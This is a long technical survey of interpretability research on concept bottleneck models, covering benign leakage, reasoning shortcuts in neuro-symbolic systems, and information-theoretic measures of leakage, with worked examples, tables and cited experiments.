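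The dataset of four animals shows what each condition rules out. If an unnamed unit records whether the animal has scales, it supplies the missing bit and the named unit supplies the other, so both conditions hold. If the unnamed units record both scales and legs, sufficiency still holds but localization fails, because the named unit adds nothing. The label predictor could then ignore "has legs", in which case correcting that concept would have no effect. If the unnamed units record nothing, localization holds but sufficiency fails, and the model has to guess again.

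The conditions cover the bottleneck but not the label predictor, which might use a well-organised bottleneck badly. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is accurate and responds properly to corrections.

### A loss on the corrected model

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training objective. For each training example, the procedure sets every named concept to its true value, computes the answer again and penalises the error:

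L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after all the corrections. The full objective is L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int. Computing L_int takes only one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10 per cent. Independent training, in which the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, is the limiting case as λ_int grows without bound.

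Minimizing this loss pushes the residual toward sufficiency. If the loss on the answer is cross-entropy, the lowest L_int any label predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts and the residual are known. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so it can lower this minimum only by raising I(Y; R | C), the left-hand side of the sufficiency condition. In the animal example, H(Y | C) is 1 bit, so the loss reaches zero only when the residual supplies the whole bit about scales.

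The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the true relation between the bottleneck and the answer, although the label predictors in the experiments are single linear layers. It also assumes that an intervention changes only the concept's own part of the bottleneck. The proof therefore supports sufficiency but does not show whether training produces localization.

For localization, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on neural networks' general tendency to settle on simpler solutions when several fit the data. Under L_int, the true value of "has legs" is always available in the named unit. It is simpler for the label predictor to read the value there and for the unnamed units to carry only what is missing than for the encoder to store the value twice.

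He tested this on a network with no concept loss. During training he picked 22 neurons near the network's output and, to compute L_int, set each one to the true value of a bird attribute. Afterwards the neurons' own values predicted their attributes with an average AUC of 81 per cent, where 50 is guessing, although nothing in the loss directly rewarded a match. This is good evidence that the loss pushes information towards the neurons it corrects, but it doesn't measure localization directly. Estimating the mutual information is probably intractable when the bottleneck is large, and Espinosa Zarlenga lists finding better ways to measure benign leakage as an open task for the field.

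### Birds with 22 attributes

He made an incomplete list by keeping a random quarter of the 28 groups of bird attributes, leaving 22 of the 112 attributes. He then used L_int to train a hybrid model with the 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones. For comparison, he used an independently trained model with only the 22 named units, which he treats as non-leaky because its label predictor learned from true labels.

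| Model | Species correct | Concept AUC | Top-five weights shared with the non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-leaky | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 (second training run) |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | | | 2.01 |

The hybrid model identified far more species and predicted the attributes almost equally well. It also responded to corrections, unlike the hybrid without L_int.

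The last column compares how the models use the attributes. Both label predictors are linear, so each species has one weight for every unit in the bottleneck. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five units with the largest weights in each model and counted the overlap. The hybrid with L_int shared an average of 4.31 units with the non-leaky model, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values. Five units drawn at random from the hybrid's 522 would include about 0.05 of the non-leaky model's five on average. The pattern held for longer and shorter lists.

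He asks why people who call the non-leaky model interpretable shouldn't also call the hybrid interpretable. He considers the general claim that leakage destroys interpretability unfalsifiable, because the field has no agreed way to measure interpretability.

### How much the unnamed units decide

The overlap shows that the strongest single weights for a species mostly belong to named attributes, and usually to the same ones as in the non-leaky model. It doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on the 500 unnamed units together. A named unit with a weight of 2 can change a species' score by at most 2, because its value lies between 0 and 1. Five hundred unnamed units with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 would change the score by 50 if they all pushed the same way, and none would appear among the top five weights. The unnamed units' values also have no fixed range, so a small weight on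 one may matter more than a large weight on a named unit.

The unnamed units seem to matter a great deal for accuracy. The hybrid's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher, so it was right and the non-leaky model wrong on at least a quarter of the test photographs. The two models predict the attributes about equally well, so most of the gap must come from information outside the 22 attributes. Some of that information may even pass through the named units, because the hybrid was a jointly trained soft model and concept AUC can stay high while a unit leaks.

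A more direct test would be to disable the 500 units and see how far accuracy falls. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) criticises the field for never measuring this loss, notes that a label predictor could in the extreme ignore the concepts completely, and proposes a "Sidechannel Independence Score" as a measure. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird comparison includes no such figure. Another of his experiments shows that the concern arises in practice. On a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and about 20 examples of each, he randomly switched off 75 per cent of the unnamed units during training to stop them memorising the examples and to push the label predictor towards the named concepts.

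He replies to this worry that partial explanations are still useful, that experts' explanations are often partial, and that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The last point is true of the bird's species but not of the model's prediction, which in a strict bottleneck follows entirely from the 22 named values and the weights. In the hybrid, these explain only part of the prediction. Benign leakage may leave the meaning of a named value unchanged, but the value then explains less of the prediction.

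### A counterexample to the two conditions

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues published a proof that the two conditions don't guarantee that correcting a concept helps. The group includes Espinosa Zarlenga himself and a co-author of Parisini's paper on leakage. The construction in their proof fits the four animals.

Suppose the unnamed unit records only whether the encoder's prediction for "has legs" and the presence of scales are the same (both yes or both no) or different. The label predictor can still work out whether there are scales by combining this record with the prediction. If the encoder wrongly predicts legs for a snake, legs and scales are both "yes", so the record is "same" and the model answers "lizard". When a user corrects "has legs" to "no", the record stays "same", so the label predictor infers that there are no scales and answers "earthworm". The correction fixed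 the error about legs but created one about scales. If confusing a reptile with a worm is worse than confusing two reptiles, the correction has made the model worse. The proof shows that this harm can be arbitrarily large when the missing concept matters enough to the answer.

Localization holds exactly here, because the named value, given the record, adds one bit about the answer, the same amount as the true concept. But that bit, combined with the record, reveals whether the animal has scales. Localization compares amounts of information and doesn't check what the information is about. Sufficiency holds approximately. If the encoder is wrong about legs 1 per cent of the time, the residual falls short by only 0.08 bits. The construction depends on that shortfall, so it doesn't refute a version of the definition that requires exact sufficiency, though trained models are unlikely to meet that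 requirement.

The proof shows that such a case can exist, not that it is common. Verghese and colleagues found related problems in hybrid bird models trained with L_int. Correcting every attribute no longer made the answers worse on average, but 91 per cent of the sampled sequences of corrections at some point made the answers worse than they were with no correction. They don't reject benign leakage as a goal, but they propose to judge it by every partial set of corrections a user might make, and they add a second loss for that purpose.

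### High-risk uses

Critics of leakage also raise a safety objection. A label predictor with access to extra information can learn to rely on spurious correlations, known as shortcuts, and may use information that raises privacy or fairness problems. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists this objection in *Position*, the slides for his conference talk, along with objections about corrections and interpretability, but he expresses doubts only about the other two. In the paper he calls the safety concern legitimate and sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is a fair limit on the paper's scope, but it leaves open whether unnamed units make shortcuts harder to notice. If a model relies on the make of the x-ray machine through an unnamed unit, the concept values do not show a doctor that anything is wrong.

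Parisini and colleagues had already concluded in 2025 that concept embedding models "may be ill-suited for high-risk applications". They note that such a model is about as accurate on the birds when its developers remove up to 90 per cent of the attributes from training. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this robustness to missing concepts a strength, but Parisini and colleagues take it as a sign that the accuracy comes mainly from unnamed information. They also describe a form of leakage that can arise when training includes corrections, as it does in these models. They accept that unnamed units can in principle fill gaps in a concept list, but warn that a model may rely on them so heavily that it becomes equivalent to one with no concepts. If the true concepts don't predict the answer well enough and no further labels are available, they advise against using a concept-based model for that task.

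Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. When the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that these concepts don't include. A leaky model may pick up signs of the spread and encode them in its value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

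Benign leakage would move those signs of spread into unnamed units, so the grade unit would represent only the grade. The hybrid's recommendation would probably be more accurate than that of a strict model, which doesn't use the spread. But a clinician using the strict model knows this and can allow for it. With the hybrid, she can't tell whether the recommendation already reflects the spread, so she doesn't know whether to adjust it. Whether the extra accuracy is worth this uncertainty depends largely on whether someone who knows what the concept list lacks will review each answer.

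## The case that correct predictions do not fix what a concept means

The debate over leakage is about what information a concept value carries beyond its named meaning. Both sides largely assume that a unit named "has legs" records whether something has legs. Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso, Andrea Passerini and colleagues dispute this. They argue that even when a system obeys all its rules, answers correctly and passes on only a yes or no for each concept, its concepts can still have the wrong meanings, a failure they call a reasoning shortcut.

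Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with rules that people have written. A concept encoder turns the input into concept values, as in a bottleneck model, but a fixed rule replaces the learned label predictor. Developers usually train these systems on final answers only, because concept labels are expensive. The concept names then come from the rule, and the training data does not mark which images contain, say, a pedestrian.

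In 1976 Drew McDermott warned AI researchers against naming the parts of a program after what they hope the parts do. In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the problem of connecting raw perception with abstract concepts, and treats reasoning shortcuts as failures of grounding in Harnad's sense. McDermott's warning applies too, because renaming "pedestrian" and "red light" to "A" and "B" throughout the rule would not change training on final answers.

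### A pedestrian or a red light

The usual example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. Each training image is labeled only "stop" or "go".

For each image, the encoder gives a probability p that there is a pedestrian and a probability r that there is a red light. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this type, computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it under the rule. Here that gives

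P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

Suppose the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and the encoder gives p = 0.2 and r = 0.9. Both concepts are wrong, but P(stop) is 0.92, so the prediction is right and the loss is small. Raising either probability would reduce the loss further, but a small rise in r increases P(stop) eight times as much as an equal rise in p, because the slopes are 1 − p = 0.8 and 1 − r = 0.1. Training on this image therefore mostly raises r, which is already too high.

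A scene can be one of four kinds: neither hazard, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. An encoder that treats all scenes of one kind alike maps each true state to one predicted state, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible maps. To get every answer right, the encoder must map "neither" to "neither", because no other predicted state leads to "go". It can map each of the other three states to any of the three predicted states that lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps get every answer right, and only one of them is the intended map.

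The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. One swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports every hazard as a red light and never detects a pedestrian. More images of the same kinds can't separate these maps from the intended one, because all 27 give the right answer on every image.

When M concept states lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of maps by M^M, provided all the states occur in training. Marconato and colleagues also use a version of the rule with a third concept, "green light", in which the car may go only if the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light. Seven of the eight states then lead to "stop", so 7^7 = 823,543 maps get every answer right.

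The differences between the maps matter once someone uses the concepts for another task. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Suppose a team moves the trained encoder into an ambulance with the rule "stop only for a pedestrian". Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance forward in at least one kind of scene that contains a pedestrian. Another 8 would always stop it for pedestrians but also at red lights with nobody in the road. Only 4 would be right in every scene. The team's accuracy figures for the original car would be the same for all 27 maps.

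This count covers the maps that training permits. It doesn't give the probability that a real network will learn a particular map, and some maps may be much easier to learn than others.

### The formal definition

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training data but differs from the true distribution. A shortcut is therefore an optimal solution to the problem the developers set, so a concept error that better training would correct is not a shortcut.

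Let g be a true concept state, α a map from true states to predicted states, and β the rule. The number of maps that fit is

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data],

where the term in brackets counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting one for the intended map gives the number of shortcuts. The formula assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that these determine the answer. It counts only maps that send each true state to a single predicted state. A network can also hedge between several maps, and for DeepProbLog every such optimal mixture consists of maps that the formula counts, as long as the assumptions hold.

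The formula shows what a developer can change: the rule, the concept states that occur in the data, the training objective (which can add further conditions) and the range of maps that the network can express. For the original stop-or-go rule, different training data give these counts:

| Training data | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Stop/go labels on all four kinds of scene | 27 |
| Stop/go labels, but no scenes with both hazards | 36 |
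| Stop/go labels, and pedestrian labels on every scene | 4 |
| Stop/go labels, and labels for both concepts except on scenes with both hazards | 3 |
| Stop/go labels, and labels for both concepts on every scene | 1 |

Pedestrian labels also constrain the red-light concept. In a scene without a pedestrian, the stop/go label then depends entirely on the red light, so the encoder has to get that right too. The three remaining shortcuts make mistakes about the red light only when a pedestrian is present, where the car has to stop anyway. The fourth row shows that an encoder can fit every label on scenes with one hazard and still misreport scenes with two, so labels need to cover combinations of hazards.

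Training on a second task can rule out as many maps as concept labels do. If the team also trained the encoder on the ambulance's correct decisions, the number of maps would fall from 27 to 4, as with pedestrian labels, because the ambulance stops if and only if there is a pedestrian.

A second task helps to the extent that it distinguishes states that the first one does not. In a digit example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, a system whose encoder reads one digit at a time learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Sixty ways of reading the four digits get both sums right, including one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the products, 20 and 6, cuts these to four, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. The overview's claim that only the intended reading remains is therefore wrong.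 Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 instead of the products would leave only the intended reading.

### Digits and driving

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks learn shortcuts when trained. The last two use the rules as a penalty during training. In the first experiments, the training data contained every possible combination of concepts. The researchers trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, then counted how many had learned a shortcut.

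One task was to say whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, and every run of every system learned a shortcut. The other was to add two handwritten digits, and the share of runs that learned a shortcut was 96.7 per cent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent for Semantic Loss and 100 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks. One reason is that an encoder that sees both digits at once can swap them without changing the sum. When the researchers built the encoders to process each concept separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases.

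Processing the digits separately was no longer enough when the training data left out some digit pairs. The researchers trained on 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all with both digits even or both odd. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, up to a maximum of 100. The three systems scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums but no more than 0.3 on the digits, so they usually reached the right sum from misread digits.

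A third experiment tested whether adding a second task helps. With sums alone, the systems scored zero on the digits. With products alone, they scored between 37.6 and 78.1. With both tasks, all three scored at least 98.3 on the digits and on the answers. This is strong evidence that a well-chosen second task can help systems identify the digits correctly, though the experiment used very few digit pairs.

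Wrongly learned concepts can cause errors when inputs appear in new combinations. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use MNIST-Half, which has only four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three readings of the digits satisfy all four. One of the two wrong readings reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. An encoder that learned it would get every training sum right, but given a 3 and a 4 it would report a sum of 5 instead of 7.

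BDD-OIA is a dataset of images from real driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right). Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog on this dataset because it guarantees that the actions comply with the rules. The table gives average F1 scores on test images.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
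| The same, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Encoder trained on concept labels only, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Anyone who chose a model by its action score would prefer the first model to the last, although its concepts are far worse. Adding concept labels to DeepProbLog raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3, so a developer who looked only at action scores would have had no reason to collect the labels.

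Not every concept error in the first row is a shortcut in the strict sense, since an action score of 71.4 is well short of a perfect fit. Even with concept labels, the concept score did not rise much above 60, partly because poor annotations for turning left lowered that part of the score. The comparison between the rows is more informative than the absolute scores, which come from networks of 2023 or earlier.

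### When the rules are enough

If the rule gives a different answer for every concept state, correct answers do fix the concepts. A system that had to output 0 for neither hazard, 1 for a red light, 2 for a pedestrian and 3 for both could not confuse the two hazards and still answer correctly. Real tasks rarely have such a rule, because they usually have far more concept states than answers.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, derived a more general condition. If only the intended map remains in the count, every encoder that fits the data as well as possible has the intended concepts, including encoders that spread probability over several concept states. The result requires the assumptions behind the count and also extremality, which means that a system spreading probability over concept states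 with different answers must always be less confident than it could be by committing to one of those states. DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss satisfy this. But the result applies to perfect fits to unlimited data, which no real system achieves.

Marconato and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth that, with finite data, a low error on the answers can guarantee a low error on the concepts. The proof applies when one network reads each part of the input separately, as with two digits, and repeating one value in every position gives a different answer from repeating any other value. Adding two bits meets this second condition, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. Asking whether two bits differ does not, since the answer is "no" for both 00 and 11, and an encoder that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. The bound on the concept error scales with the k-th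 root of the answer error, where k is the number of parts, so the guarantee weakens as k grows. With two digits, an answer error of 1 per cent bounds the concept error at around 10 per cent, up to a constant.

Checking whether a given set of rules leaves room for shortcuts is hard in general. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete. A single alternative map, which is quick to check once found, is enough to show that a shortcut exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out every alternative. All known methods for this can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard.

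These are worst-case results, and small problems remain manageable. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for alternative maps and tested it on eight benchmark domains. A tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts, on the assumption that the encoder processes concepts separately.

A developer also has to decide which maps to search. The main analysis by Takemura and colleagues considers only one-to-one maps, in which two true values never share a predicted value. Both wrong readings in MNIST-Half send two digits to the same value, so a search limited to one-to-one maps would miss them and report no shortcuts. Of the 27 maps for the car, only 6 are one-to-one. The program can also search the other maps, and a safety check should include them. The paper does not give a general description of when rules determine the concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*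 (2026) addresses that question by studying the symmetries of the rules.

### Remedies and their limits

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive and must cover the relevant combinations. Large general-purpose models can supply labels cheaply, though they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts. Prototypes need fewer labels. The developer provides a few labelled examples of each concept, and the encoder classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. This works if each concept's examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, which is harder to achieve for street scenes than for digits.

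Editing the rules requires no labels. In the car example, a developer can add the constraint that a red light and a green light never appear together. An encoder that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rules whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. But finding such constraints takes expertise, and some tasks have none to add. The rule of addition, for example, can't be made stricter without changing what addition is.

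Another family of remedies adds a training objective that needs no labels, such as requiring the system to reconstruct the input from its concepts. This rules out maps that merge different concepts, since a single value "4" can't reproduce both a 2 and a 4. It doesn't rule out swaps, because a consistent exchange loses no information. Another objective penalizes the encoder for using some concept values more often than others. It has a similar weakness, and no proof supports it. In the experiment with even and odd digit pairs, no single remedy was enough for any of the three systems. Combining concept labels with the penalty brought the digit score to 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 88.0 for DeepProbLog, but only to 41.5 for Semantic Loss.

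Processing each object separately removes many shortcuts. It would remove all 26 in the car example if the pedestrian value could depend only on pedestrians and the red-light value only on red lights. In a real street scene, though, something has to find the pedestrian and the traffic light first, and a system that can do this already has most of the concept. The 2026 overview tabulates results on the driving data for four remedies (concept labels, prototypes, the equal-use penalty, and a method that infers likely concept labels from the answers), none of which prevented all shortcuts.

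Correcting the concepts' names after training works only if the system has learned the right concepts under the wrong names. Of the 26 shortcuts in the car example, exchanging the two names repairs only the one that simply swaps the two concepts.

Other researchers accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to make the system uncertain about the concepts they affect. The bears method trains a small group of encoders, usually 5 to 10, and pushes them towards different maps. If one encoder outputs a pedestrian where another outputs a red light, their average is uncertain, while the encoders still agree on green lights. The developer then knows which concepts to distrust or to label first. An ordinary encoder that treats its concepts as independent usually can't represent this uncertainty. If it gives a pedestrian and a red light a probability of 0.5 each, to represent that one or the other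 is present, independence implies a 25 per cent chance that neither is, which lowers the system's confidence that the car should stop. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step.

Two other methods from 2026 change how the rules guide training. Takemura and Inoue connect each output of the network to exactly one statement in the rules, and report far fewer shortcuts than earlier systems on variants of the digit tasks. In one of these tasks, the network has no labelled examples of 6 and instead gets the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule without learning from it, by never reporting a 9 for a rotated image. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) still trains on answers alone but adds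 background knowledge that makes some concept combinations more likely than others. This can help only if that knowledge distinguishes the intended combination from the alternatives. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require substantial annotation remains an open problem.

### Wrong information and extra information

In a reasoning shortcut, the concept value holds the wrong information, whereas in leakage it holds extra information. Suppose the four kinds of scene are equally common and the encoder has swapped the two concepts. Its "pedestrian" value then carries one bit about red lights and none about pedestrians. The true pedestrian label also carries one bit, so the learned value holds the same amount of information. Rounding doesn't change the value because it is already a yes or no.

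Checking a concept against its labels can miss leakage, as it did with the bone-spur scores that encoded the severity grade. The same check catches the swapped car concepts, because their concept accuracy is 50 per cent.

The usual measures of leakage count some shortcuts as leakage because they compare the learned value with the true label. If the encoder reports every hazard as a red light, its "red light" value is the same as the answer "stop". That value carries 0.81 bits of information about the answer, while a true red-light label carries 0.31, and the difference counts as concepts-task leakage. The swap counts as interconcept leakage because the "pedestrian" value is much more strongly related to red lights than real pedestrians are. Marconato and colleagues similarly write that, in the car's shortcut, the "red light" concept may also contain information about other objects.

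The distinction matters because rounding addresses leakage, while concept labels address shortcuts. A standard concept bottleneck model has a label for every concept on every training example, which leaves little room for shortcuts on the combinations of concepts that the labels cover. Which image features its encoder responds to is a separate question. Bottleneck models become vulnerable to shortcuts when some concepts have no labels or when new combinations appear.

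Bottleneck models have an additional problem because they learn the label predictor as well as the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to this case and found that existing methods often fail to meet the conditions for recovering both, even when combined with several remedies. Even if concept labels make the concepts accurate, the model can still learn the wrong rule. Suppose a model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. With perfectly accurate concepts, a label predictor that subtracts the second digit's parity from the first is correct on all three kinds of pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1 instead of 1.

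## How leakage is measured and what causes it

Concept accuracy reveals a swapped concept but usually not leakage. Parisini and colleagues showed this on three synthetic datasets, using pairs of models that are indistinguishable by the usual accuracy measures. TabularToy adapts a task from Mahinpei and colleagues in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of three concepts hold. dSprites contains flat images of squares, ellipses and hearts, and 3dshapes contains rendered images of solid objects.

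| Dataset | Concept values and weight λ | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 |
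| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.674 |

The intervention score is a difference between two accuracies:

S_int = (accuracy of a separate label predictor trained on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model after every concept is set to its true value)

A score of zero means that the model's own label predictor handles true concept values as well as one trained on them. In the last row of the table, the model got every answer right from its own concept values but only about 33 per cent right from the true ones. Nearly all of its concepts were already correct after rounding, so the corrections mainly replaced intermediate values with 1 or 0. The label predictor had depended on those intermediate values.

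Parisini and colleagues treat such a fall in accuracy as proof of leakage, but they do not treat the lack of a fall as proof that a model is free of it. Whether corrections are a good measure of meaning is a separate dispute. The intervention score is a single number for the whole model, so it can't be used to identify which concepts leak or what kind of information they carry.

### Leakage in a two-concept example

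Parisini and colleagues therefore proposed two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score, CTL, applies to one concept at a time:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the answer's entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The score is the share of the answer's uncertainty that the learned value removes, minus the share that the true value removes. A negative difference counts as zero, because it means the encoder learned the concept poorly. A model's CTL is the average score over its concepts.

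They illustrate leakage with a task in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts holds. If, for simplicity, each concept holds for half the inputs, independently of the other, the answer is "yes" three times out of four and has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. When the first concept holds, the answer is "yes" and no uncertainty remains. When it doesn't, the answer depends on the second concept and has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the first concept's true value therefore leaves 0.5 bits on average, a reduction of 0.31 bits, or 38 per cent.

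Suppose an encoder produces these values:

| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Value for the first | Value for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 1 |

Every value rounds to the correct label. But the answer is "no" exactly when the first value is 0.1, so that value alone removes 100 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer. Its CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The second value doesn't leak, so its CTL is 0 and the model's average is 0.31.

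The interconcept leakage score, ICL, compares pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The two true concepts are independent, so the second term is zero. The first learned value reveals the second concept whenever it is 0.1 or 0.4, which is half the time, so the two learned values share 0.5 bits. Their entropies are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41. Both scores measure the same leak here, because the extra information about the answer is also information about the second concept.

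### How other measures score the same model

Researchers have proposed several other measures, and they disagree about this small model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the Oracle Impurity Score in 2023. Computing it requires training a small network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the learned value of the other. The AUC of each network goes into a grid. A second grid records how well the true values predict each other, and the score is the distance between the two grids. In the example, the first learned value predicts the second concept with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the true value, which gives a score of 0.38. The calculation doesn't use the answer, so the score misses extra information that concerns the answer but no other concept, such as the severity grade hidden in a model whose only concept is "bone spur".

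Makonnen and colleagues measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the learned values together give about the answer once all the true concepts are known. In the example this is zero because the two true concepts already determine the answer. It would also be zero for any model on the bird photographs when every bird of a species has the same attributes. The surplus-accuracy test, which Margeloiu and colleagues applied to one knee sign at a time, has the same limitation.

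Makonnen and colleagues' measure, conditional mutual information, does have an advantage over CTL and ICL, which consider learned values one or two at a time. Suppose one concept value contains a random bit and another records whether that bit matches a missing fact that holds half the time. Neither value alone gives any information about the fact, so CTL and ICL can both be zero. The two values together determine the fact, and conditional mutual information counts this leakage if the fact affects the answer.

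*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a score based on F1. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the learned values.
3. Record how far the second classifier's F1 score exceeds the first's, counting negative gaps as zero.
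4. Average the gaps and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

A classifier that has only weakly relevant concepts should do badly, so a good result suggests that their learned values contain other information. In the example, the two concepts correlate equally with the answer, and the score is 1 if the leaking concept comes first and 0 if it comes second. The order matters less with dozens of concepts. The paper also notes that a linear classifier may miss information that a concept value encodes non-linearly.

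The readings for the two-concept model are:

| Measure | Reading |
|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% |
| Accuracy above the best predictor from true concepts | 0 |
| Information beyond all true concepts | 0 bits |
| CTL | 0.31 (0.62 and 0 for the two concepts) |
| ICL | 0.41 |
| Oracle Impurity Score | 0.38 |
| F1 gap | 1 or 0, depending on the order |
| Intervention score | 0.25 if the label predictor uses only the first value; 0 if it combines both suitably |

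Conditional mutual information, which is zero here, tests whether a model's answers draw on facts outside the concept list. CTL is needed to test whether the first value can be read as evidence for the first concept alone. Here that reading would be misleading, even though the concept list is complete.

CTL and ICL can miss some failures. If an encoder swaps pedestrians and red lights, and the two are equally common, both scores are zero. Each learned value still shares as much information with the answer as its true label does, and the swap doesn't change the relationship between the learned values, which ICL measures. Because the scores are averaged over concepts, one completely leaking attribute among 112 raises a bird model's CTL by less than 0.01. Parisini and colleagues therefore also report scores for individual concepts, and found that some leaked far more than others in the same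 model.

### Estimating the information

In the example, the information can be calculated exactly because the probabilities are known. In a trained model, researchers have to estimate it from a finite sample of learned values, most of which occur only once.

Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger estimator. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour when two quantities are plotted together, then counts the examples within that distance on each quantity alone, n₁ and n₂. With N examples in total, the estimate is roughly the average of ln(3N/(n₁n₂)). If the quantities are unrelated, many examples are close on one but far apart on the other, so the counts are large and the average is near zero. If they are closely related, the counts are small and the estimate is high.

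Moreau and colleagues estimate the distribution of each concept value by placing a small bell curve on every observed value and adding the curves. They do this for all examples together and separately for each answer class. The more the class distributions differ from the overall one, the more information the value contains about the answer. The calculation is smooth, so developers can also use the result as a penalty during training.

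Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the learned values. Each classifier's average cross-entropy loss estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and the difference between the two losses estimates the leakage. The method requires probabilities that match how often the classifier is right, so they first calibrate both classifiers.

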